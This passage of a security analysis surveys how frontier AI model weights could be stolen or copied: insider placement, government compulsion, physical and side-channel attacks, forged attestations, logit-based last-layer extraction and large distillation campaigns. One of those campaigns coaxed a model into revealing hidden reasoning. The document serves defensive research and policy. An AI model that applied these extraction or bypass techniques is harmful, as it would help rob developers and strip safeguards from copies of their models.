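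Cases involving North Korea provide much better evidence. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. The employer sends a laptop to an American address, where an accomplice plugs it in and installs remote-access software so that the worker appears to be in the United States. Christina Chapman ran such a "laptop farm" in Arizona and helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy, identity theft and money laundering conspiracy, and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison.

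Most of these workers seem to want wages, but some take data. In a related case in 2025, American prosecutors alleged that someone used a fraudulently obtained job to open export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

These cases suggest that RAND's experts underrated candidate placement by weaker attackers when they scored it 1 for OC3. The North Korean scheme relied mainly on stolen identities, cheap software and a house full of laptops, all of which a criminal gang could obtain. A gang would find it harder to recruit skilled workers, whereas North Korea can order people to do the job. A score of 2 for OC3 would still be easy to justify, and under RAND's rule it would move the first defences from SL4 to SL3.

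Being hired also does not guarantee access to the weights, and a remote contractor who fixes a website is unlikely to have it. A company could make the North Korean method much harder by interviewing candidates in person, checking their identity when it hands over the laptop, or letting staff work with the weights only on site.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was not authorized to use the room, checking behind the television.

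The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and on November 24 a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is set for January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

Prosecutors say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's computer, and that many of them may include trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Both claims appear in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

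Prosecutors also say the Saudi government paid for his wife and child's one-way tickets out of the country, and that a Saudi military officer later rebooked them. His lawyer replies that the officer is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

The charge doesn't allege spying, though senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. The judge who ordered the engineer's release said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

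The discovery shows that someone managed to hide a recorder in a sensitive room that had no camera at the time. The case should not be counted as candidate placement or as an attempt to steal weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A microphone can record conversations, which may contain valuable know-how, but it can't capture a model.

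### What prosecutions leave out

A conviction is strong evidence of what an insider took, and often of how, but much weaker evidence of who was behind the theft. Ding and Jin were both convicted of theft and acquitted of economic espionage. The acquittals mean that prosecutors lacked proof, but they don't rule out state involvement. A recruiter using a false identity would leave this gap in the evidence, because even the insider might not know who the real client was.

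Prosecutors' choice of which cases to bring also affects the public record. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the record overstates China's share of insider theft.

Other cases never reach a court. The company may not notice the theft, or may prefer to dismiss someone quietly, and a prosecutor may decide that a trial would reveal too much. A developer therefore can't use the number of prosecutions to estimate how likely its own staff are to leak. None of the cases above involved the weights of a leading model.

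Prosecutions are least informative about access that breaks no law, because there is nothing to prosecute.

### Partners, investors and evaluators

RAND defines organizational leverage as financial or legal pressure that an adversary gains over a company. RAND's only example is the US government's accusation that Huawei used ordinary business with American companies to steal trade secrets. Organizationally approved access means some or all of a company's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps for money. The table lists who could get a copy of the weights in these and similar ways.

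| Who | By what right | How they could get the weights | What would limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or deployment partner | Hosting or licensing contract | Runs the model on its own machines | Sealed chips; logs the developer can check; the same security level for every copy |
| Investor | Shares, a board seat or a side agreement | Arranges a partnership or supplies software that gives access | Keeping financial and technical rights separate; review of foreign stakes |
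| Acquirer | Purchase of the company or its assets | Becomes the owner | Merger and foreign-investment review; conditions on the sale |
| Outside evaluator | Testing agreement | Receives a copy, if the tests need one | Tests through an interface or on the developer's machines |
| Government | Statute, court order or contract | Orders the developer or its cloud provider to hand the file over | Courts; narrow orders; control split between countries |

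Deployment partners are the most common case. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that Microsoft was the only outside party to which it gave the weights of its unreleased models. Even under that policy, Microsoft, with its own staff and suppliers, had to be as secure as OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which puts the model's weights on government hardware.

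A partner with a lawful copy of the weights can misuse it by training the model further or running it without the agreed limits. This breaches the contract but can be hard to detect, because the developer can't see what happens on the partner's machines. Confidential computing could help if the chip decrypted the weights only for programs the developer had approved.

Investors usually have no right to a copy of the weights, but RAND describes an indirect danger in which an investor encourages its portfolio company to work with another institution, which then gets legitimate access. The developer may never realise that the investor had a hidden purpose. A US government committee can review foreign investments, including, since 2018, some minority stakes that come with a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. This power does not cover American investors.

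A company can obtain weights openly by buying the developer that owns them. Weights could also be sold after a bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny reports that 42 state attorneys general asked a court to reject a sale that would give an anonymous buyer the chat histories of more than 21 million accounts at the chatbot company Character.AI. Those are customer records, not weights, but a failed developer's creditors could have the same interest in selling its models to the highest bidder.

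Evaluators pose the easiest security problem because most of their tests need only the model's answers. OpenAI said in the same 2023 statement that outsiders used its most capable models through an interface. Tests that retrain a model or examine its internals need more access, but evaluators can usually run them on the developer's own servers.

### Powers to demand data

Several laws that don't mention model weights could be used to obtain them. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help.

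Article 35 of China's Data Security Law (2021) is more specific. It requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, and it requires those agencies to follow a strict approval procedure. The law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which would include a file of weights. Both laws set conditions on the authorities, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company would have little chance of enforcing those conditions against the security services.

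American powers are more scattered:

- Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president put defence-related orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Section 705 of the same act lets the president obtain information through subpoenas, required reports and inspections. The Biden administration relied on the act when it required developers to report who held their weights.
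- The CLOUD Act (2018) makes providers under US jurisdiction hand over customer data covered by a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. A European developer that rents servers from an American cloud company could therefore be affected.

None of these clearly authorises the US government to take a copy of a private company's model. Section 705 covers information, and it is unclear whether a court would count a terabyte of weights as information. Section 101 covers goods and services, so it may support an order to run a model for the military better than an order to hand the model over.

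In the best-known attempt to compel a technology developer, a magistrate judge ordered Apple in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the Act allows such an order.

Anthropic faced a similar threat in February 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove limits on military use of its models. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not who held the weights. Still, a government that can order a company to change a model may have less need to take the weights.

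Governments can also apply pressure more directly. RAND reports that US border officers detained an American NASA employee returning from Chile and pressed him to allow a search of his work phone. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

### Is lawful access a theft vector?

A home government doesn't fit into RAND's five classes of attacker, because RAND assumes a foreign state acting in secret. With one lawyer and a court order, a home government might get weights that a foreign service couldn't get with 1,000 people and $1 billion. RAND acknowledges that pressure from the home state makes defence much harder, but it doesn't adjust its scores or benchmarks to account for that pressure.

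Most SL5 measures wouldn't help much against a government order to hand over the weights either. An isolated network keeps outsiders out, but the company's own administrators would carry out the order. A company could split the decryption key between staff in several countries, so that no single government can compel enough of them. This works only if the staff abroad are free to refuse an instruction from head office, and few companies would want to allow that.

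There is a good argument for leaving lawful access out of an inventory of thefts. A security team's job is to stop intruders, and a company that designed its systems to defeat its own country's courts could be breaking the law. Warrants and licences also come with some accountability, unlike theft. Listing lawful access alongside theft could suggest that a developer is insecure because it obeys the law.

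The opposite argument is that once a copy exists outside the developer's control, someone can misuse or steal it, even if it was handed over lawfully. Lawfulness also depends on the jurisdiction. If a Chinese agency used Article 14 to obtain an American company's weights from a partner in Shanghai, the order might be lawful in China, but the company would still regard the transfer as theft.

RAND's list falls between these positions. It includes approved access, which RAND defines as access gained with the cooperation of a company's leaders. But the only example RAND gives is the FBI's court-authorised wiretap tool, which is a case of legal compulsion.

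The inventory would be clearer if it separated the question of whose copies of the weights need protection from the question of who should have a copy. It should list everyone who lawfully holds the weights, including governments, because their copies can also be stolen and need the same protection. Choosing a security level doesn't settle whether a particular government ought to have a copy, which is a political and legal question.

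## Demonstrations and cases of physical entry, emanations and air-gap crossing

A thief who can touch a server, or get close enough to pick up its signals, may not need a login or any legal right to the weights. Ten of RAND's 38 vectors work this way. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, and the other three are air-gap crossing, side channels and eavesdropping. Criminals and spies have used most of the ten in real attacks. The public evidence for the rest comes from laboratories, where the attacker owns the target and can try as often as they like.

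### Getting into the building

The table gives an example of each physical vector from RAND's appendix.

| Vector | Example | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keyloggers, which record keystrokes, on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. They hoped to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. | Field |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | A USB device from a car park at a Middle Eastern base infected the US Defense Department in 2008. | Field |
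| Devices in other locations | During a trip to China in 2007, someone reportedly copied the US commerce secretary's laptop. | Field, unproven |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | An attacker opened dozens of hotel rooms with a homemade device. | Field |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | Researchers froze memory chips, disturbed a chip's clock or voltage, and fired lasers at transistors. | Laboratory |
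| Armed break-in | Intruders at a Chicago data centre incapacitated a guard and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. | Field |
| Military takeover | Soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. | Field |

None of these attackers was after model weights. The Chicago thieves took equipment worth thousands of dollars, presumably to sell it.

The Chicago and hotel cases still make two of the experts' scores look low. The experts gave criminal gangs (OC3) a score of 1 for both armed break-ins and evasion of physical access controls, yet people with no apparent state backing have done both. A score of 2 would be reasonable for each, even though a hotel door is much easier to open than a data centre and the Chicago thieves may not have been the highly trained agents that RAND's definition of an armed break-in requires. Defences against both vectors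 would then start at SL3 instead of SL4.

Some of the equipment is cheap. According to RAND, a USB drive that types commands into a computer costs $80, and a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control costs $180. The main deterrent is the risk of arrest, but a capable organisation can avoid most of that risk by anonymously hiring local criminals.

Breaking into protected hardware takes more skill, although hobbyist work suggests some of the methods are spreading. Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, describes an experiment in which a brief voltage drop defeated the factory locks on an Nvidia card, turning a card sold with 8 gigabytes of memory into an accelerator with 80. The experiment unlocked disabled features but did not extract a secret, so it is only indirect evidence about chips that protect encryption keys.

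Physical access also gets around limits on network traffic, because someone at the server may be able to copy the weights to a drive. At SL4, RAND therefore bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines that hold the weights, and requires the developer to remove the machines' USB ports or fill them with glue. Even two people together need further approval to reach those machines.

### Crossing an air gap

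An air-gapped network has no connection to other networks, but people still carry files in and out of it. An attacker can infect an ordinary computer and wait for an employee to carry the malware across on a USB stick. The malware then copies files from the air-gapped network to the stick and sends them out the next time someone plugs the stick into a connected machine.

The security company ESET (2021) examined all 17 malicious frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks, which had appeared over 15 years. All 17 were built for espionage and used USB drives. According to RAND, state actors were suspected in every case, and many of the frameworks operated for years before being detected. Almost half ran automatically when someone inserted the drive.

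TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

All 17 frameworks targeted only Windows, according to SecurityWeek. Most AI servers run Linux, so these tools would not work on them, but a state that can write such malware for Windows can presumably write it for Linux too. The size of the weights is a bigger obstacle. An unwitting employee with a 64-gigabyte USB stick would need 16 trips to carry out one terabyte.

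Researchers have also found ways to send data across an air gap without a drive. Malware can transmit ultrasound through a computer's internal speakers, or use a disk cable or the memory circuits as a radio antenna. All of these methods require malware already on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby, and RAND cites no theft that used them. They still affect the choice of defences, because removing the speakers and Wi-Fi card, as SL4 requires, doesn't stop malware from transmitting through the memory circuits.

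Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks detected unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. SL4 includes a similar test, in which software that the developer plants next to the weights keeps trying to contact the outside world.

### The arithmetic of size

The time needed to send out stolen data is

t = S / r

where S is the size of the data in bits and r is the speed of the channel in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. A link capped at 10 megabits per second would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, to send it.

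By comparison, a typical strong encryption key has only 256 bits, so a channel that leaks one bit per second would reveal the whole key in a little over four minutes.

| Speed of the channel | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 250,000 years | About 4 minutes |
| 12,700 bits per second | 20 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 million bits per second | About 9 days | Under a thousandth of a second |

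The middle row corresponds to a limit RAND suggests for SL4, under which all data leaving the protected machines in a year totals at most 5% of the size of the weights. RAND says the exact threshold needs more research. If a thief could compress the weights sixteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, the 20 years would shrink to 15 months.

Slow channels therefore threaten keys much more than weights. A limit on outgoing data protects the weights, but no practical limit could stop a key from leaking, because a single short message can contain one.

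A thief who has the key also needs the encrypted weights, which might come from a stolen disk or a forgotten backup that the developer may not have guarded closely because it was encrypted. Changing the key later doesn't protect that copy, since the old key still decrypts it. The better defence is to generate the key inside protected hardware and never let it out, which RAND requires at SL4.

### Eavesdropping

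Someone who taps a cable between two data centres can record the weights when the developer sends them at full speed for its own reasons, so the thief doesn't have to push them through a capped link. If the traffic is encrypted, the thief gets only an encrypted copy and again needs a key.

RAND gives two examples of eavesdropping: a flaw in the video-call program Zoom, and the laser microphone, which picks up speech from a distance. Neither is a tapped data cable. RAND says the Soviet Union was using laser microphones by 1947, from up to 1,600 feet away. Nobody built a laser until 1960, so the Soviet device presumably used an ordinary beam of infrared light. RAND says a basic laser microphone now costs a few dollars to build.

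Overheard speech might reveal a password or something useful for blackmail, but it endangers research ideas more than weights. RAND's 2026 inventory, which is about such ideas, describes them leaking through conversations and visible screens.

### Reading weights from a chip's radio signals

A chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes, which also changes its radio emissions. To find a weight, an attacker feeds the model known inputs and records the power use or emissions many times. The attacker then calculates how much energy the chip should have used for each possible value of the weight. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one.

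In the BarraCUDA attack, researchers used this method on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), they placed a probe next to the chip and made about 15 million recordings over 10 days. They already knew the model's architecture and could choose its inputs.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the method much more efficient. They attacked a newer Jetson's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in large language models. A graphics chip does many calculations at once, which normally hides the signal from any single one, so the researchers added up the predicted energy use of all the calculations that shared a weight. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image model, typically with hundreds of thousands of recordings or fewer.

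Each of those weights takes up one byte, so a one-terabyte model is about 3.5 billion times larger. One set of recordings can help recover many weights, so the time needed wouldn't grow in proportion, but Horvath and colleagues still call extracting a full model a challenging problem. Their attack also relied on setting some inputs to zero, which an attacker can't do with a language model because the model first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

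Horvath and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, running on an RTX 4090 graphics card, with an antenna 100 centimetres away behind glass. They tried to recover three weights, assuming for each that they already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. This is good evidence that the signal carries information about the weights, but they say that exploiting it from this distance is not yet practical. Metal shielding would block the signal.

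A thief would need to steal far fewer weights if a company had only adapted an open model. LoRA, a common method of adaptation, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the thief could download the open model and extract only the extra ones. This is a concern for companies that sell adapted models, but it doesn't help someone trying to steal a leading developer's own model.

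Side-channel attacks on keys are much closer to practical use. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Intelligence agencies have used related methods in the field. According to RAND, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

### Why the experts disagreed about side channels

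RAND doesn't explain why its experts disagreed so sharply about side channels, but it is probably partly because some pictured stealing the weights and others pictured stealing a key. An expert who imagined the whole model leaking through a radio signal would call the attack infeasible, as many did, while one who imagined a leaked key could reasonably call it feasible. RAND counts any step that directly helps the thief as a success, which favours the second reading.

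The experts also had different evidence. American officials knew about leaking emissions during the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on the subject appeared in 1985. An expert who has worked with secret methods may therefore have good reasons for a high score that they can't share with an academic who has read only public research.

A successful experiment shows that a signal exists and that someone can read it under test conditions. It doesn't give a success rate against a guarded building, where the attacker must get a receiver close to the right machine and keep it there. In a data centre, the attacker must also deal with many chips running side by side, each handling requests the attacker hasn't seen. Researchers also seldom publish their failures.

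These are reasons to expect lower success in the field, but states have much larger budgets than universities. The experts gave criminal gangs a score of 1, standard state operations 2 and the strongest state operations 3. These scores fit the evidence fairly well if they refer to stealing keys, but they would be much too high for directly stealing a complete model.

### Attacks on confidential computing

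Confidential computing, which RAND's experts saw as a strategic next step, is meant to protect the weights of a running model even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the rest of the system cannot access. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running and on what hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version extends this protection to the graphics chip.

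A developer can keep its weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine with a valid attestation. Anyone who can forge an attestation may therefore be able to get the key.

Since 2025, researchers have broken the protection at least four times with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
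| Battering RAM (2025) | Makes several memory addresses lead to the same place; costs under €50 | Extracts secrets from protected memory |
| Wiretap (2025) | Records encrypted traffic to older DDR4 memory | Builds a dictionary that links encrypted values to the original data |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Records encrypted traffic to modern DDR5 memory; costs under $1,000 | Extracts an Intel attestation key |
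| DDRop (2026) | Makes the memory discard new data, so the processor reads old data | Forges Intel attestations; also affects AMD |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits the way the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address identically. The researchers built a dictionary of encrypted values, watched the processor use its secret key, and looked up each value they saw to work out the key. They could then sign false attestations. In one test, they passed Nvidia's check while running programs on a graphics chip with no protection. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000.

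The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). It also requires control of the operating system's kernel, its core program. An outside burglar would find it difficult to get both physical access and control of the kernel, but a cloud provider's administrator may already control the kernel and have a reason to be in the room.

Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which a defender might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports an interposer that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

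AMD considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct the encryption with an update, so a full repair needs new hardware.

This is a problem for SL4, because RAND requires confidential computing that protects against physical attacks. The makers of these processors say their products don't meet that condition. Guards and locked rooms can partly compensate for this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker has to install the interposer on the machine, which is harder in a tightly guarded data centre. Some services now check that a processor is in a known, secure location before they trust its attestation.

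Two papers disagree about whether Nvidia's newer graphics chips encrypt model weights in the chip's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted and that its successor, the B100, encrypts it, although no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in that mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) says that even the newer generation stores the weights unencrypted, though it controls access to the memory. A developer that relies on this encryption should confirm with Nvidia that its chips provide it.

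*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. A developer that releases its keys to any machine with a valid attestation would need to stop trusting affected processors, even those in the best-guarded data centres, because the attack needs no physical access.

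## Experiments on extraction, distillation and machine-learning software

Side-channel attacks require the thief to get near the chip, but model extraction (working out the weights from the model's answers) and model distillation (training a copycat model on those answers) require only a customer account. These are two of RAND's five AI-specific vectors, and the other three go through the software around the model. RAND's experts agreed mainly that all five were hard to rate. Most of the evidence published since then concerns distillation.

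### How answers reveal a model's last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model ends with a multiplication. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W:

z = W × g

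The result, z, contains one score (a "logit") for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, the hidden dimension or width. In the first Llama models, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and h ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

The attack exploits this difference in size. In a tiny model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, each answer is a list of three scores. Every such list is a mixture of the same two columns of W, so all the answers lie on one plane. Once an outsider has seen two different answers, every later one is a combination of those two, and the outsider can conclude that h is 2.

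Carlini and colleagues found the same thing with a real model, the small open model Pythia-1.4B. They sent it more than h random prompts and stacked the answers in a table. In exact arithmetic, the number of independent answers (the table's rank) would equal h. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so the researchers computed the table's singular values, which measure how far the answers spread in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. The number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width.

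The calculation also yields the last layer itself, up to an unknown h × h matrix G. The attacker gets W × G instead of W. If the rest of the model produced G⁻¹ × g instead of g, the answers would be identical:

(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × g) = W × g

The answers therefore can't reveal W exactly. To run the stolen layer, an attacker would still need matching versions of the layers before it.

### What the attack cost and what the vendors changed

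OpenAI's interface didn't show all the scores. It gave log probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a reference token R. For each boosted token i, they could then calculate

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

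where y is the log probability that the interface returned. Working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gave them the full list of scores, relative to R.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

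OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team recovered the whole layer for ada and babbage but gave only estimates for the other models, to protect their weights.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the paper came out. One defence the paper suggests is to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive but not impossible. A version that used no log probabilities still recovered scores accurately, though it needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Every version needed logit bias, so removing that feature would block them all, but customers would no longer be able to use it to control the model's output.

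The last layer contains a small share of a model's weights. In the largest of the first Llama models, it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million of the 65 billion weights (0.4%). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because the simple algebra no longer works once the model applies non-linear operations between layers. Earlier researchers had extracted complete networks, but only very small ones of a simpler type that accepted any numbers as input, whereas a language model accepts only tokens.

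Follow-up work has refined the result without getting much deeper into the model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) uses the fact that a model's final normalization step puts every hidden state on a sphere. The scores then lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), and fitting its shape determines G up to a rotation or reflection, which removes roughly half of the unknown numbers in G. The paper also finds that the model's answers can reveal a bottleneck one layer further down, where the model compresses its information into fewer dimensions. This exposes a detail of the architecture but leaves the layer's weights unknown.

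### Copying behaviour instead of weights

In distillation, the copier collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. This doesn't recover any of the original model's weights. The student has its own weights and often a different architecture. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

News reports often don't distinguish distillation from weight extraction. Lawfare, for example, describes distillation attacks as "also known as model extraction attacks". A headline about model extraction may therefore not be about stolen weights.

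Distillation can involve more than collecting answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek also had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against a set of criteria. The grades could serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Step-by-step reasoning is valuable because the student model can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

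### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Two developers have published detailed counts. OpenAI's are in Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

| Developer and date | Accounts or users | Volume | Companies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Over 16 million exchanges | MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million), DeepSeek (over 150,000) |
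| OpenAI, September | 4,000 users on July 24 and 25; 15,000 suspicious users by July 28 | 16,000 prompts on July 24 and 25 | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity |

Google also reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

Limits on individual accounts don't help much because the copiers spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. OpenAI's average four prompts per user over two days. The copiers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

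The campaign against OpenAI aimed to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. The copiers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the copiers didn't break the encryption or get into a database.

The evidence for the scale of the distillation is stronger than the evidence for which companies did it. Anthropic says it identified the companies using evidence such as internet addresses and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check the data. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and put the total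 at billions of tokens. The agencies' agreement makes the accusations somewhat more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records. China's embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk testified in a California court in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" used distillation of OpenAI's models to train its own.

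### How much the copies gain

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the number of queries is a crude measure of impact. Researchers have often seen training on a stronger model's answers make the student model worse, and working out how to use the answers is itself a research problem.

Measuring how much a student model gains from copied answers requires training the same model with and without them. Companies accused of copying have no reason to publish such a comparison, and their accusers can't run it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which OpenAI ran on coding and defensive security tasks. Student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. This supports hiding the reasoning, but it doesn't show how close either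 group came to the original model.

Developers have concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

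These are large improvements, but both companies measured their own defences. OpenAI's test can include only the tricks its testers thought of, and the July campaign used a trick that OpenAI called novel. The copiers can still train on the final answers, which the service has to provide. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning harms honest customers, who use it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

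Another defence leaves the model's reasoning visible but makes it less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities with which a model chooses each token, so that a student model learns much less from the text while the original model stays useful.

### Does distillation belong on the list?

The case against including distillation is that none of the usual protections for weights, such as encrypting them, isolating servers and screening staff, can stop it. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 64 gigabytes of text, far less than a terabyte of weights, and all of it would be answers that the service meant to send. The useful defences, such as checking who opens an account and spotting coordinated prompts, are the job of the team that runs the service.

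Distillation also fits RAND's definitions badly. RAND's scope includes "mimicry" of weights but excludes misuse of legitimate interfaces, and distillation is arguably both. The experts' test of success was stealing the weights, which distillation never directly helps anyone do, so it is unclear what the scores for distillation measure.

The argument for including it is that developers protect weights to keep others from using the model's abilities without their consent. Guarding the file achieves much less if a rival can get most of those abilities as a customer. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 16 billion tokens in the example above would cost $160,000, well within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. Anthropic adds that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is also true of stolen weights.

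The disagreement depends mainly on how good the copies are. A student model that matches its teacher on coding but falls behind elsewhere is a commercial loss, and perhaps a security problem if coding is the dangerous ability. It doesn't replace the original model, which someone who stole the weights could run and retrain at will. Inventories should probably include distillation, so that nobody forgets it, but assess it separately from the security levels. Otherwise a policymaker may think that a model at SL5 is safe from copying.

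### Flaws in the software that runs models

The software that trains and runs models is mostly new and often open source, and it has to handle valuable data very quickly. Three older cases show different ways it can fail.

**PyTorch-nightly (2022).** PyTorch is a widely used toolkit for building models. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public Python registry under the name of one of PyTorch's own components. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real one. It collected login keys and files from the user's home directory, but only files smaller than about 100 kilobytes. That limit would have excluded a set of model weights, but the package would still have collected the key to the server that held them.

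**LeftoverLocals (2024).** Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found that some graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read data left by another. The researchers used this to reconstruct another user's conversation with an open model of seven billion weights. Nvidia, whose chips most large developers use, said its products were unaffected.

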